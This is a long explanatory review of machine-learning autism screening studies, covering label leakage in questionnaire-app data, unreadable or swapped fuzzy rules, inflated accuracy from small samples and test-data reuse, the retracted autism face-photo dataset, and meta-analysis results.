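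Each test used 88 children, so an accuracy of 98.73% means about one mistake per test. The new design clearly improves on the older fuzzy network, which used ANFIS to set up its membership functions and made about 23 mistakes per test.

It is harder to argue that the fuzzy network improves on anything else. Naive Bayes, which did best on the children, is one of the simplest classifiers. It looks up how common each answer is in the two groups and multiplies the resulting probabilities, treating the answers as unrelated. The fuzzy network came first only among the adolescents. Each test included just 31 of them, so one person could change the score by more than three percentage points, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference from naive Bayes.

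Some of the figures can't be right. The abstract gives the children's accuracy as 97.73% instead of 98.73%. Accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity, but neither number lies between the reported values of 97.16% and 96.78%. The adult results have the same problem. For naive Bayes on the children, the paper lists a sensitivity and a specificity of exactly 100%, which would make the accuracy 100%, not 99.82%. The column headed "AUC" contains balanced accuracy, according to the paper's own formula. The table is probably good enough for a rough comparison, but differences of one or two percentage points aren't meaningful.

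Even a rough comparison with clinicians raises a question about this result, though. Naive Bayes made almost no mistakes using ten yes-or-no answers and a few personal details, while experienced clinicians spend hours on an autism assessment and still disagree about some children.

### Label leakage

The near-perfect scores come from label leakage, a flaw in which the inputs contain the information used to make the label. The app gives each answer 0 or 1, adds up the ten numbers and automatically assigns the label from the total. The public files then list the ten answers as inputs and that label as the output to predict.

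Logistic regression can reproduce such a label exactly. If the app assigns "yes" to anyone who scores more than 6, the program needs only to give every answer a weight of 1, add them up, subtract 6.5 and output "yes" when the result is above zero. This program would be 100% accurate, but a parent could get the same results by adding up the answers by hand.

Testing the program on people left out of training does not reveal the problem, because the app labelled those people by adding up their answers in the same way. Cross-validation shows that the program has learned a rule that works on new records, but not whether that rule is related to a diagnosis.

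A program that matched the questionnaire's labels perfectly would repeat all of the questionnaire's mistakes. If the labels came from the AQ-10 at the same cut-off, for example, the program would miss the same 31% of autistic patients with restrictive eating disorders that the AQ-10 missed. A program with 98% accuracy would disagree with the questionnaire about 2% of people, and nobody could tell from these data which of the two was right.

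So the comparison of seven classifiers mostly ranks them by how well they approximate the sum of the questionnaire answers. The older fuzzy network did this poorly, which may be due to its design, but the ranking doesn't help a clinic because staff can calculate the sum directly.

### The 2026 audit

In *Label leakage unmasked*, Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) measured how much of the published performance comes from this flaw. They combined two of Thabtah's public datasets, one with the Q-CHAT-10 answers of 1,054 toddlers and the other with the AQ-10 answers of 6,075 children, adolescents and adults. They first compared the labels with the scores.

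| | Labelled "yes" | Labelled "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Toddlers scoring more than 3 | 728 | 0 |
| Toddlers scoring 3 or less | 0 | 326 |
| Older people scoring 6 or more | 1,804 | 1,076 |
| Older people scoring less than 6 | 0 | 3,195 |

Among the toddlers, the rule "more than 3" matches the label in every case. For the older group, Ben Ammar and Karamti call the rule approximate, because 1,076 people reached the AQ-10 cut-off of 6 but were still labelled "no".

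There is probably a simpler explanation. Al-diabat writes that the app gives a "yes" only for scores above 6. If all 1,076 people scored exactly 6, the rule for older people is exact as well, with a cut-off one point higher than the one on the form. The audit's results support this. When the programs were given the score, the best of them classified everyone correctly in every test, which would hardly be possible if people with the same score had different labels for no visible reason. NICE also once printed "more than 6" as the cut-off by mistake.

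Whatever the reason, the labels don't match the published questionnaire. Under the form's instructions, a doctor should consider referring all 2,880 older people who scored 6 or more. The dataset labels 37% of them as not autistic, so a classifier trained on it learns to mark such people as not needing referral.

Ben Ammar and Karamti then trained 16 models on three versions of the combined data. The first contained everything, including the score. The second left out the score but kept the ten answers. The third had only age, age group, sex, jaundice at birth and whether a family member was autistic. They also tried the third version on each dataset separately, and without the information on age. The table shows the results of the best models.

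| What the program could see | AUC |
|---|---|
| Score, answers and personal details | 1.000 |
| Answers and personal details | 0.946 |
| Personal details only | 0.766 |
| Personal details only, older people | 0.733 |
| Personal details only, toddlers | 0.615 |
| Personal details without age, everyone | 0.536 |

The 0.946 is lower than expected, since the questionnaire score is just the sum of the answers. Combining the datasets may have made the sum harder to learn, because column A1 holds a different first question for toddlers than for adults, and the two questionnaires have different cut-offs. The researchers also left most of the programs at their default settings.

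Even the AUC of 0.766 is inflated. About 69% of the toddlers have a "yes" label, compared with 30% of the older people, so a program can do better than chance by working out which dataset a person came from. Based on the counts above, a program that knew only the dataset would have an AUC of about 0.61. Within the toddler dataset, where knowing the dataset doesn't help, personal details gave an AUC of only 0.615. Without age, the AUC on the combined data fell almost to chance.

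More powerful models made little difference. Ben Ammar and Karamti compared three types, including neural networks designed for tables, and the best models of each type scored within 0.04 of one another when given only personal details. The researchers conclude that nobody should use any of these models in a clinic without first testing it against diagnoses. That includes the model that scored 0.766, because its label comes from the questionnaire. The audit therefore doesn't show how well age or family history predicts autism.

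This flaw also occurs outside autism research. Ben Ammar and Karamti cite a survey that found some form of leakage in at least 294 papers from 17 scientific fields. In the autism data, it is easy to overlook because the label column looks like a diagnosis. *Early Detection of Autism Spectrum Disorder (ASD) in Children using Machine Learning* correctly explains that the app assigns the label from the score, but then interprets the share of "yes" labels among the toddlers as showing that "approximately 69.1% of toddlers worldwide are affected by ASD". That figure is the share of positive results among toddlers whose families had chosen to use an autism app. The actual rate among American eight-year-olds is about 3%.

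*Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* (Sollis, Wall and Washington, 2025) reports that Thabtah himself worked on this problem in 2022. He used a self-organising map, a network that groups similar records without seeing any labels, to derive new labels independently of the score. Classifiers did significantly better on the refined data. But the new labels still came from the questionnaire answers, and groups of similar answers should be easy to recognise from those answers, so the improvement doesn't show that the labels were any closer to a diagnosis.

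### What happened when clinicians made the diagnosis

Sollis and colleagues tested whether a program trained on questionnaire scores can predict a clinician's diagnosis. They trained one model on Thabtah's 1,054 toddlers, whom they call the New Zealand sample, and another on 506 toddlers from Saudi Arabia. In both datasets, the label was whether a toddler scored more than 3 on the Q-CHAT-10. They call this "a circular prediction task" and did it to find out how few questions could replace all ten.

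The researchers removed the least useful inputs one at a time until each model had four questions left. Both models kept the questions on pretend play, following a parent's gaze and simple gestures such as waving. The paper's discussion names eye contact instead of gestures as the third shared question, but its results show that only the Saudi model kept eye contact. In cross-validation, the four-question models had an AUC of 0.95 for New Zealand and 0.98 for Saudi Arabia. Each model also had an AUC of at least 0.95 on the other country's toddlers.

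Sollis and colleagues then tested both models on 252 Polish toddlers. Specialists had assessed the children with the ADOS-2, the ADI-R and the DSM-5 criteria and diagnosed 135 as autistic. The New Zealand model's AUC fell to 0.85 and the Saudi model's to 0.87. Sensitivity and specificity depended on the threshold, and the researchers had chosen the lower threshold in advance to catch more autistic children. For comparison, they trained a four-question model on the Polish diagnoses and cross-validated it.

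| Model | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.5 | 79% | 80% |
| New Zealand | 0.3 | 91% | 50% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.5 | 74% | 85% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.3 | 84% | 80% |
| Poland | 0.5 or 0.3 | 84% | 90% |

At the lower threshold, the New Zealand model wrongly flagged about half of the 117 toddlers in Poland who were not autistic. The same model had a specificity of 71% on the Saudi toddlers at that threshold. A clinic that relied on that figure would have expected about 34 false alarms in Poland but got about 58.

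The tests differed in more than the label. The Polish families lived in another country, answered in another language and came from specialist centres instead of an app. The Polish model learned from real diagnoses in the same sample it was tested on, and its AUC was still only 0.91. So a diagnosis seems harder to predict from four answers than a questionnaire total is, even when the program learns from the right labels. The further drop to 0.85 and 0.87 would then come from training on scores, the change of country, or both. The size of each drop is uncertain because the margins of error are wide, at 0.13 for the New Zealand model and 0.11 for the Saudi one.

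Sollis and colleagues cite a similar comparison by Rahman and Subashini, who trained deep neural networks separately on data from Thabtah's toddlers and from the Polish ones. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity 99% on Thabtah's data, where the label was the questionnaire score, but 93% and 83% on the Polish data, where the label was a clinician's diagnosis. The network trained on the Polish data made more mistakes even though it had more information about each child, from all 25 questions of the full Q-CHAT.

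The Italian study by Tartarisco and colleagues also used clinical diagnoses. Its best classifier, a support vector machine, was 95% accurate with all 25 questions, 91% with the 14 most useful and 87% with the ten that make up the Q-CHAT-10. Sensitivity fell further, from 90% with 25 questions to 65% with the ten, which means the short form would miss about one autistic child in three.

The 65% sensitivity needs some caution, partly because it doesn't fit the reported accuracy of 87%. More than half of the Italian children were autistic, so with a sensitivity of 65%, the accuracy could be at most about 81%, even with perfect specificity. The two figures probably come from different tests. Tartarisco and colleagues took the sensitivity from a test set of 52 children, and the accuracy may be an average over all five rounds of cross-validation. About 27 children in the test set would have been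 autistic, so a different result for one of them would change the sensitivity by nearly four percentage points. Chance could therefore also explain why three of the ten questions, on responding to one's name, eye contact and gestures, had a higher sensitivity (78%) than all ten together.

Tartarisco and colleagues' 87% accuracy with the ten questions measures agreement with clinicians, while the 98% that Akter and colleagues had reported on the app's toddler data measures agreement with a sum of the answers. Tartarisco and colleagues describe their results as in line with that earlier study, but the gap is, if anything, a rough sign of how much the leaked label inflates a classifier's accuracy.

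The Polish and Italian results are still fairly good. Parents' answers clearly contain information about whether a toddler is autistic, and a program can use it. However, both studies compared autistic children with typically developing ones, which is easier than what a clinic has to do.

### Do the fuzzy rules explain anything?

If all seven classifiers can approximate a sum, the reason to prefer the fuzzy one has to be its rules. De Campos Souza and colleagues make the same argument, pointing out that the ordinary neural network matched or beat theirs on the data for children and adults, but that nobody can learn anything about autism from that network.

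They printed two of the 17 rules from one run, in which the network was right about 90.91% of the time. Each rule has 19 conditions. These are the main ones:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a "yes" | 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 |
| Number of "yes" answers | 3 | 7 |
| App's result | "Weak no" | "Weak no" |
| Person | Very young girl, United Kingdom | Very young girl, Spain |
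| Who filled in the form | The girl herself | The girl herself |
| Network's conclusion | Autistic | Not autistic |

If "yes" means that the answer earned a point, both conclusions are reversed. The app would label a girl with three points as not autistic and a girl with seven as autistic. The most likely explanation is a mistake in translating the network's numbers into words. Swapping "yes" and "no" gives the first girl seven points and the second three, and both rules then agree with the app. This mistake wouldn't change the accuracy, but it would badly mislead a parent or doctor who used the rules to learn which behaviours are signs of autism.

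The app's result is also among the conditions, so the network could use that result as well as the ten answers it was based on. To use such a network on a new child, someone would first have to run the app, which already gives a result.

Other conditions make little sense as descriptions of a child, because very young girls don't fill in questionnaires about themselves. But each rule comes from the centre of a group, which can combine features that no actual person in the group has.

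A reader also can't tell which of the 19 conditions matter, because the printed rules leave out the weights and the paper's advice on how to read them is backwards.

Al-diabat printed all 29 of his rules, so a reader can check them against the addition they are supposed to reproduce. The shortest rule gives "no", with a certainty of 0.99, whenever questions 3 and 6 both score 0. An eight-year-old white boy who scores 0 on questions 3, 5 and 6 and 1 on the other seven has a total of 7, so the app labels him "yes". FURIA wrongly labels him "no", because that short rule applies to him and none of the 11 rules for "yes" does.

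Errors like this are hard to avoid because rules that join conditions with "and" are poorly suited to expressing a sum. Expressing "at least seven of the ten" exactly takes a separate rule for every set of seven questions, which makes 120 rules for "yes" alone. FURIA's 11 rules cover the most common combinations of answers in the data but miss some of the others.

Some of the rules also contain conditions unrelated to the label. One of them gives "yes" for a child who scores on questions 2, 4 and 10, is young and is Asian. The app ignores ethnicity when it adds up the answers, so this rule must reflect a coincidence among the 509 children. It can still change a result, because FURIA in its standard form settles conflicts by adding up the certainties of the rules that apply on each side. Suppose two five-year-olds, one white and one Asian, give the same answers as the boy above. The white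 child gets "no", because the one "yes" rule that applies has a certainty of 0.98 and the "no" rule has 0.99. For the Asian child, the ethnicity rule adds another 0.94 to the "yes" side, so the result is "yes".

The 29 rules are barely fuzzy. The answers are all 0 or 1, and only three rules contain a condition that can be partly true. That condition is the child's age, which the app doesn't use to calculate the score.

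Al-diabat also counted how often each question appears in the rules and concluded that questions 4, 7 and 9 are particularly influential in detecting autistic traits. But the app gives all ten questions the same weight. A question might appear more often because its answer tends to match the others, which makes it a good predictor of the total score. The count can't show which behaviours matter most to a clinician making a diagnosis.

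These examples are still part of a good argument for readable rules. Without the printed rules, readers of the paper by de Campos Souza and colleagues would have no reason to suspect that "yes" and "no" had been swapped. The paper's main list of inputs also leaves out the app's result, but the rules show that it was used. The ethnicity condition in Al-diabat's rules would be equally hard to spot in the weights of an ordinary neural network. A doctor who sees it in the rules can object to it and ask for its removal without knowing how FURIA works.

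Readable rules can also show a clinician why the program flagged a child. If it flagged her because she rarely answers to her name, the clinician can check her hearing. This is much more useful than a score alone, provided that the rule actually produced the result and its words mean what they appear to mean.

The readability argument doesn't favour fuzzy rules in particular. A small decision tree or a logistic regression with ten weights is at least as easy to read. On the app's data, the most readable explanation is a one-line rule that adds up the points and checks whether there are more than six, and this rule always matches the label.

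Measures of readability don't show whether the rules are true either. Nauck's index, one of the two that Prasad and Shukla used, gives higher scores to systems with fewer conditions and simpler categories. The two rules that have "yes" and "no" swapped would get the same score as the corrected ones.

Data like the Italian study's would allow a fairer test of fuzzy rules, because parents rated each behaviour on a five-step scale and clinicians made the diagnosis. The graded ratings could be converted into degrees of membership, and a rule that also worked on new children would be a finding about autism. Researchers would still have to compare the rules with logistic regression on the same answers.

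### A smart toy that detects autism

Claims about fuzzy neural networks also extend well beyond questionnaire data. Jadi (2019), in *Improving the Communication for Children with Speech Disorders Using the Smart Toys*, proposes a toy with cameras, sensors and a loudspeaker that monitors a child's face, walk and tone of voice. It is meant to correct the child's speech, switch from a male to a female voice if the child seems unhappy, and alert the parents by email or text if, for example, the child hits his head against a wall. In the conclusion, Jadi writes that the work concerns applications of fuzzy neural networks that help "both parents and doctors to detect the children suffering with autism".

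Nothing in the paper supports this. Jadi mentions a test of the monitoring equipment but reports no participants, diagnoses or accuracy. The prediction part of the toy uses ordinary neural networks trained by backpropagation, and the design contains no membership functions or fuzzy rules. It is also unclear what the toy should look for, because the paper's table of behaviours that indicate a disorder includes kicking a ball, building towers of blocks, speaking in sentences of two to four words and following two-step instructions, which are all ordinary for a two-year-old.

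## What else makes published accuracy too high?

Label leakage accounts for the near-perfect scores on the app's records. Studies with other kinds of data also report accuracies that their programs would probably not reach in a clinic. Some researchers compared obviously autistic children with only a few others. Some chose their measurements using the test data, relied on unchecked labels, or tested a program on people whose data had been used to train it.

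### Comparisons that are too easy

An ADOS session takes 60 to 90 minutes to run and score. In *Use of Machine Learning to Shorten Observation-based Screening and Diagnosis of Autism* (2012), Wall, Kosmicki and colleagues set out to shorten it. They used score sheets from Module 1, the version for children with little or no speech, in which the examiner rates 29 items. They tried 16 types of decision tree and kept one that needed only eight items. It classified every child correctly in cross-validation.

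Only 15 of these children were not autistic. Eleven came from the main archive, which also supplied the 612 autistic children, and four came from a second archive. The ADOS has a middle category for children with milder traits, but Wall and colleagues left it out because it had too few children. The program therefore only had to separate the most clearly autistic children from a few who fell below the cut-offs.

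Testing specificity required new children who were not autistic, and the archives set aside for testing had none. The researchers therefore simulated 1,000 of them, drawing a score for each item at random from the scores of the real non-autistic children in the training data. The classifier correctly identified 94.4% of the simulated children as not autistic. But the simulated children added no information beyond the scores of the few real children, which had already been used to train the classifier.

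The label was also the ADOS's own category, which comes from adding up item scores and applying cut-offs. The program was therefore partly relearning that calculation, much like the programs trained on the app's data. Using only eight items also wouldn't save much time, because an examiner has to run the whole session to rate any of them reliably.

In 2015 a team of engineers and autism researchers repeated the analysis. They used a newer download of the main archive, with 942 autistic and 12 non-autistic children, and a second collection with 858 autistic and 102 non-autistic children. When they retrained the same type of tree on the newer download, it used nine items, only five of them from the original eight. The table gives the balanced accuracies from their comparison of the eight items with the 21 that Wall's group had dropped.

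| Items available to the classifier | Main archive, milder group left out | Second collection, milder group left out | Second collection, milder group included |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original eight | 87% | 94% | 83% |
| The other 21 | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| All 29 | 96% | 99% | 90% |

The dropped items did at least as well as the eight chosen ones, so there was nothing special about the eight. In the main archive, the difference between 87% and 96% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes mostly from specificities of 75% and 92%, or 9 and 11 of the 12 non-autistic children. The second collection is better evidence because it had 102 non-autistic children, and there all 29 items did better than the eight by a statistically significant margin.

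Including the milder group lowered the balanced accuracy by 9 percentage points with all the items and by 11 with the eight items. The size of this drop depends on the mix of children. The published predictive values are consistent with these results only if children with milder traits made up about half of the autistic children in the test, but they made up 8% of those in the collection. A clinic that sees many less obvious cases should still expect a considerable drop.

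Wall's group had also shortened the ADI-R, the long parent interview, from 93 questions to seven. On new data with 1,976 autistic people and 17 others, the short version correctly classified 99.7% of the autistic people but only nine of the 17 others. This study, too, had left out people between the two extremes. The 2015 team found a balanced accuracy of 99% for telling the extremes apart, but only 78% for telling autistic people from those who had narrowly or partly missed the interview's criteria.

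Wall's group answered some of this criticism with a larger test, reported in *Testing the accuracy of an observation-based classifier for rapid detection of autism* (Duda, Kosmicki and Wall, 2014). They ran the eight-item classifier on 2,616 score sheets from five archives, including the milder group and 283 real children whom the ADOS had placed off the spectrum. Many of these 283 had joined the research because someone suspected autism or a learning delay, so they were a more realistic comparison group. Sensitivity stayed at about 97%, but specificity fell from 94% among the simulated children to 77% with the original ADOS scoring as the reference and 84% with the newer scoring.

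That is a respectable result for eight items, but the archive that had supplied most of the training data also supplied 817 of the sheets. Duda and colleagues do not say whether they removed the children already used for training. Any overlap could have raised the sensitivity but hardly the specificity, since only 14 of the 283 non-autistic children came from that archive.

The check against clinicians' diagnoses was weaker. The classifier correctly identified 15 of the 18 children who were not autistic, a specificity of 83%. But it classified 38 children as not autistic, and clinicians had diagnosed 23 of them as autistic. The negative predictive value was only 39%, mainly because 98% of the children in this check were autistic.

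The retest still relied on items from full ADOS sessions. Wall's group later addressed this objection by switching to home videos. In *Mobile detection of autism through machine learning on home video*, Tariq, Daniels and colleagues (2018) asked people without clinical training to rate behaviour in three-minute clips, which doesn't require an ADOS session.

### Small samples and choices made on the test data

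Published studies of autism classifiers tend to report lower accuracy when they have more participants, even though a classifier should do better with more people to learn from. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, collected 55 studies that had used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people. Half of the studies had 80 participants or fewer. The correlation between sample size, on a logarithmic scale, and reported accuracy was −0.70, so differences in sample size accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy.

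Most of the studies used brain scans, but the pattern also appeared in studies that used other data. The correlation was −0.64 in the brain imaging studies and −0.90 in a mixed group of nine studies that used data such as eye movements or blood chemistry. It was −0.61 in the five studies of body movement, which were too few for a reliable result.

Vabalas and colleagues suspected that many researchers had let the test data influence the program. To see how much difference this could make, they generated data with no pattern to learn. Each simulated person had 50 random numbers and a random label, with half the people in each group, so any unbiased test should give about 50% accuracy. The samples ranged from 20 to 1,000 people.

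They processed the data the way many studies do. First they picked the most useful of the 50 numbers, then tuned the classifier's settings, and finally measured its accuracy. What mattered was which people they used for the first two steps:

- If they used everybody and cross-validated only afterwards, accuracy was well above 50%. The excess was largest in the smallest samples and had not disappeared at 1,000 people.
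- If they set some people aside at the start and used them only for the final test, accuracy was about 50% at every sample size.
- If they cross-validated the whole process, repeating the selection and tuning from scratch each time without the people in the test group, accuracy was again about 50%. This is called nested cross-validation.

Selecting the numbers using everybody's data caused most of the inflation, and tuning the settings caused much less. Some random numbers differ between the groups by chance, and out of 50, two or three will usually pass the standard test for statistical significance. To pass, a number has to differ by nearly one standard deviation in a sample of 20 people, but only by about an eighth of one in a sample of 1,000, so the chance differences that get selected are much larger in small samples. If the test people were included in the selection, their data contain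 these differences too, and the classifier appears to work even though the differences would not be present in new people.

In another simulation, the groups really differed on ten of the 50 numbers. With proper testing, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% at around 700 people. The flawed method often gave 100% with fewer than 60 people, so a perfect score in a small study can come from data that would support an accuracy of 77% at best.

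The inflation also grew with the number of measurements available for selection. A video or speech recording can yield hundreds of measurements per child, compared with ten answers from a short questionnaire. *Machine Learning to Study Social Interaction Difficulties in ASD*, which reports good results from movement data, notes that most machine-learning studies of autism used simple cross-validation and recommends nested cross-validation instead.

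Flawed testing may not explain the whole correlation. A small study with a poor result may never be published, while researchers who have spent years on a large one will usually publish whatever they find. Larger studies may also include a wider range of people, who are harder to classify. The simulations show that flawed testing alone can produce the correlation, but not how much each cause contributes to it.

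### Labels that nobody checked

In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, put together more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces, half of them labelled autistic. He downloaded pictures from websites about autism and posted the collection on Kaggle, a Google site for sharing machine-learning data, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*. Researchers then used it to train neural networks to recognise autism from a child's face. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cite a version of the dataset.

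Nobody knows who the children are, so nobody can confirm which of them are autistic. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford who downloaded the files, called the way they were made "absolute bonkers". The children or their families probably had not agreed to this use of their pictures. When another Kaggle user raised these concerns, Piosenka replied that the images were public and that he was trying to help detect autism early.

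Labels that follow something other than autism are a greater danger than random labelling errors, which usually make a classifier look worse. According to *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* in Becker's Behavioral Health, the pictures labelled autistic came from websites about autism and the others from all over the internet. A network could therefore score well by recognising differences between the sources, such as image quality or how tightly the faces were cropped. The combined questionnaire data had a similar problem.

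Whether autistic children's faces differ on average from other children's is a legitimate research question. The face and brain develop at around the same time before birth, so differences in one might reflect differences in the other. Gail Alvares, who researches autism in Australia, told The Transmitter that answering the question would take a large set of carefully standardised photographs, taken with consent, of children in whom clinicians had confirmed or ruled out autism.

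Springer Nature began retracting publications based on the dataset in November 2025 and planned 38 retractions. It decided to remove 37 of the publications, leaving only the title, authors and retraction note online. By March 2026 it had nearly finished, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large publisher of computing research, took the milder step of attaching public warnings to 25 articles. Elsevier and PLOS also retracted articles. *PLOS One* retracted and removed at least two in December 2025, months after publishing them, according to For Better Science (2026), a blog about research misconduct.

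Wiley had retracted two of its three papers in 2023, but as part of an unrelated investigation, so the retractions did not alert others to the dataset. Dozens of papers from other publishers were still online without any warning in March 2026. Kaggle had taken the original files down by May 2022, but this evidently did little to stop people from using the data. Piosenka put the files on Google Drive, and other users posted copies.

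Tim Kersjes, who handles such cases at Springer Nature, said that editors and reviewers should have caught the problem. He added that many of the papers appeared in computer science journals and conferences, where people may be less aware of ethics and privacy than in psychiatry. A reviewer who knew how clinicians diagnose autism would probably have asked who had examined these children.

### The same child in training and test

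Nobody knows who the children in the photographs are, so it is hard to tell whether several pictures show the same child. If one picture of a child is in the training data and another is in the test data, the network can classify the second correctly by recognising the child.

Studies of video, speech and movement run the same risk even when the researchers know every participant. Suppose they film 40 children, cut each film into 20 clips and put a random fifth of the 800 clips in the test set. Almost every child will then have clips in both the training and test sets. A program that has learned to recognize a child's voice, or the room in the background, can assign the label from that child's training clips. It might classify almost all the test clips correctly and still be useless for children who weren't in the study.

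Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the children between the training and test sets before cutting up the films, so that all of a child's clips are in the same set. *Machine Learning Techniques for Developing Remotely Monitored Central Nervous System Biomarkers*, a review of studies with wearable sensors, calls splitting by recording methodologically flawed and says the mistake is common.

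The overlap can also come from a simple programming error. In 2025 a journal retracted a paper by Wang and Avillach on a genetic classifier for autism. *Code Error in “Diagnostic Classification and Prognostic Prediction Using Common Genetic Variants”* (Miller, Portlock and colleagues, 2025) had shown that the classifier's code put about 80% of the test people in the training data as well. Without this error, the AUC fell from 0.955 to 0.61.

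### What the pooled results are worth

The meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, published in October 2026, averages the results of many studies and is one of the stricter reviews of autism classifiers. They searched five databases, read 102 reports in full and kept 26 studies, taking one result from each. They rejected studies that were based mainly on MRI brain scans or that counted images or clips instead of people. None of the 26 used the records from Thabtah's app, so the leaked questionnaire labels did not inflate the average.

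| Studies | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | 90.8% | 86.8% |
| Independent datasets only | 21 | 87.0% | 84.1% |
| *By method of testing* | | | |
| Cross-validation | 15 | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| One part of the data set aside | 5 | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| External validation | 5 | 94.0% | 85.6% |
| *By type of data* | | | |
| Clinical or behavioural | 9 | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Eye tracking, video or audio | 5 | 91.0% | 87.8% |
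| EEG | 4 | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Several types combined | 7 | 83.5% | 80.7% |

Some of the studies used the same people. Three drew on overlapping ADOS archives, two on an American research cohort called SPARK, and three on one group of children in Shenzhen. When Wang and colleagues kept only one study from each of these groups, the average program missed 13 of every 100 autistic people instead of 9, and wrongly flagged 16 of every 100 non-autistic people instead of 13.

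However, overlap may not be the main reason specificity fell. The five studies missing from the stricter analysis include one in which Kosmicki and other members of Wall's group classified ADOS sheets. Leaving out that study alone lowers the average specificity from 86.8% to 83.0%, so the average is not very stable.

The studies' results also differed far more than chance would explain. I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences, was about 96% for both sensitivity and specificity. The average combines tools that rate home videos, record brain activity or search medical records, so it doesn't exactly match the performance of any tool a clinic could buy.

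Sensitivity was highest in the studies that used external validation, which means testing a finished classifier on people from a different source, even though this is supposed to be the hardest test. The differences between testing methods were not statistically significant, and the five external studies were unusual. Three came from Wall's group, and in two of those the program's inputs were ratings that trained ADOS examiners had already made. Classifying people from such ratings is easier than interpreting a video automatically.

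Following the same program from one test to the next is more informative. Onyango, Wanjiku and Oketch (2026), in *Machine Learning Models for Early Autism Spectrum Disorder Detection*, give two examples of performance falling. A model that used 28 items of medical and background information had an AUC of 0.895 during development and 0.790 in independent validation. For the home-video classifier of Tariq and colleagues, the AUC fell from 0.933 to 0.860 and the accuracy from 87.7% to 75.5%. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate meta-analysis of home-video programs, which found lower sensitivity and specificity in new groups than in cross-validation.

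The comparison between types of data is no more reliable. EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, performed best, but the four EEG studies had only 222 participants in total. Each had between 40 and 77, the size at which Vabalas and colleagues found the most inflated results. The differences between data types were also not statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the evidence linking small samples to good results is inconsistent. They found a clear link among the 21 independent studies, but no significant link in the full set of 26. Among the 16 studies with a clearly defined reference diagnosis, larger samples, if anything, went with better results.

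Many individual results are very imprecise. Seven of the 26 studies had fewer than 20 participants who were not autistic, and one had only six. Pooling the studies reduces this random error, but it can't correct a flaw that most of them share. Wang and colleagues rated 23 of the 26 at high risk of bias because of how the researchers selected participants, and 18 because of how they tested the program. They also seriously doubted that the participants in 21 studies resembled the people a clinic would see.

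The reference diagnoses were less of a problem. They created a high risk of bias in only three studies, although eight more described the diagnosis too poorly to judge. Restricting the analysis to the 16 studies with clear diagnoses did not lower the average results.

Onyango and her co-authors identified a much larger pool of 237 eligible reports, largely from titles and abstracts, and looked at 20 studies in detail. They didn't calculate an average because they considered the populations, data and tests too different to combine. Where an abstract didn't give enough information to judge the risk of bias, they gave no rating. This was sensible, but it means readers can't tell from the review how many of the 237 reports are sound.

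Reading so little of each report leads to other errors. For the eight-item ADOS classifier, Onyango and colleagues list an accuracy of 100% and a specificity of 94.4%, which can't both come from the same test. The first figure comes from cross-validation and the second from the 1,000 simulated children, whom the review doesn't mention. For the shortened ADI-R, they list a specificity of 98.7% but leave out the later test in which it recognised only nine of 17 people. Such figures can circulate for years after other researchers have shown what is wrong with them.

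Both reviews nevertheless conclude that these programs might support an assessment by specialists but can't replace it. The 87.0% sensitivity and 84.1% specificity from the independent datasets are the better summary figures, but they are probably still higher than an ordinary clinic would get because of how the studies chose their participants.

### What a study should report

Readers can spot most of these flaws if a paper describes its methods fully. Wang and colleagues recommend two guidelines for this. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, covers prediction models that use regression or machine learning, and STARD-AI, from 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy that use AI. A related tool, PROBAST+AI, helps reviewers judge a model's quality and risk of bias. For an autism classifier, the most important information is:

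- **Participants.** How the researchers recruited them, and how many had milder traits or a different condition such as ADHD or language delay.
- **Diagnosis.** Who made it, by what method, and how long before or after the program's assessment. In 17 of the 26 studies, the time between the two was unclear.
- **Separation of the data.** Confirmation that no person was in both the training and the test data, and that the researchers selected measurements and tuned settings without using the test data.
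- **The final program.** Whether they had fixed the program and its threshold before the test. Otherwise they could have reported whichever version happened to do best.
- **Counts.** The number of people the program classified correctly and incorrectly in each group. Wang and colleagues had to exclude 22 reports because they couldn't work these numbers out.
- **Calibration.** Whether the stated probabilities matched the outcomes, if the program gives probabilities.

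A study can follow a reporting guideline and still be weak, but complete counts at least let readers see how few non-autistic people its specificity is based on.

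## Can a program hear autism in speech?

On average, autistic children speak at a slightly higher pitch than other children and pause for longer, but the two groups overlap so much that nobody can reliably identify an autistic child by voice alone. Some classifiers have done much better in tests, but several of these results are hard to interpret because the researchers recorded the autistic children and the other children in different places.

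The idea that autistic people sound different goes back to the psychiatrist Leo Kanner in 1943, according to *Towards a cumulative science of vocal markers of autism* (Fusaroli, Grossman and colleagues, 2021). Clinicians have since called autistic voices flat, sing-song, pedantic and hoarse. These descriptions partly contradict one another, which is one reason to measure the voice instead.

### What the program measures

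| Measure | What it is |
|---|---|
| Pitch | How fast the vocal folds vibrate |
| Pitch variability | How much the pitch moves up and down; a monotone voice has little |
| Speech rate | Syllables per minute, including the time spent pausing |
| Pauses | Number and length of silences, usually those over 0.2 seconds |
| Voice quality | Breathiness, creak, and small irregularities from one vibration to the next |
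| Turn-taking | How often the child starts an exchange or replies, and the child's share of the talking |
| Words | Vocabulary, echoed phrases, staying on a topic |

The first five need only the sound of the child's voice. Turn-taking also requires knowing who is speaking at each moment, and word choice requires a transcript. Loudness is easy to measure but depends heavily on how far the child is from the microphone, so Fusaroli and colleagues left it out.

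### From a recording to a score

Most systems that classify children by sound work roughly like this:

1. Someone records the child talking to an adult, retelling a story or playing.
2. A program labels each moment as child, adult or silence.
3. It cuts the child's speech into utterances, which are stretches of talk between pauses.
4. It measures each utterance. A widely used set of measurements has 88 numbers, most of them about pitch, loudness and voice quality.
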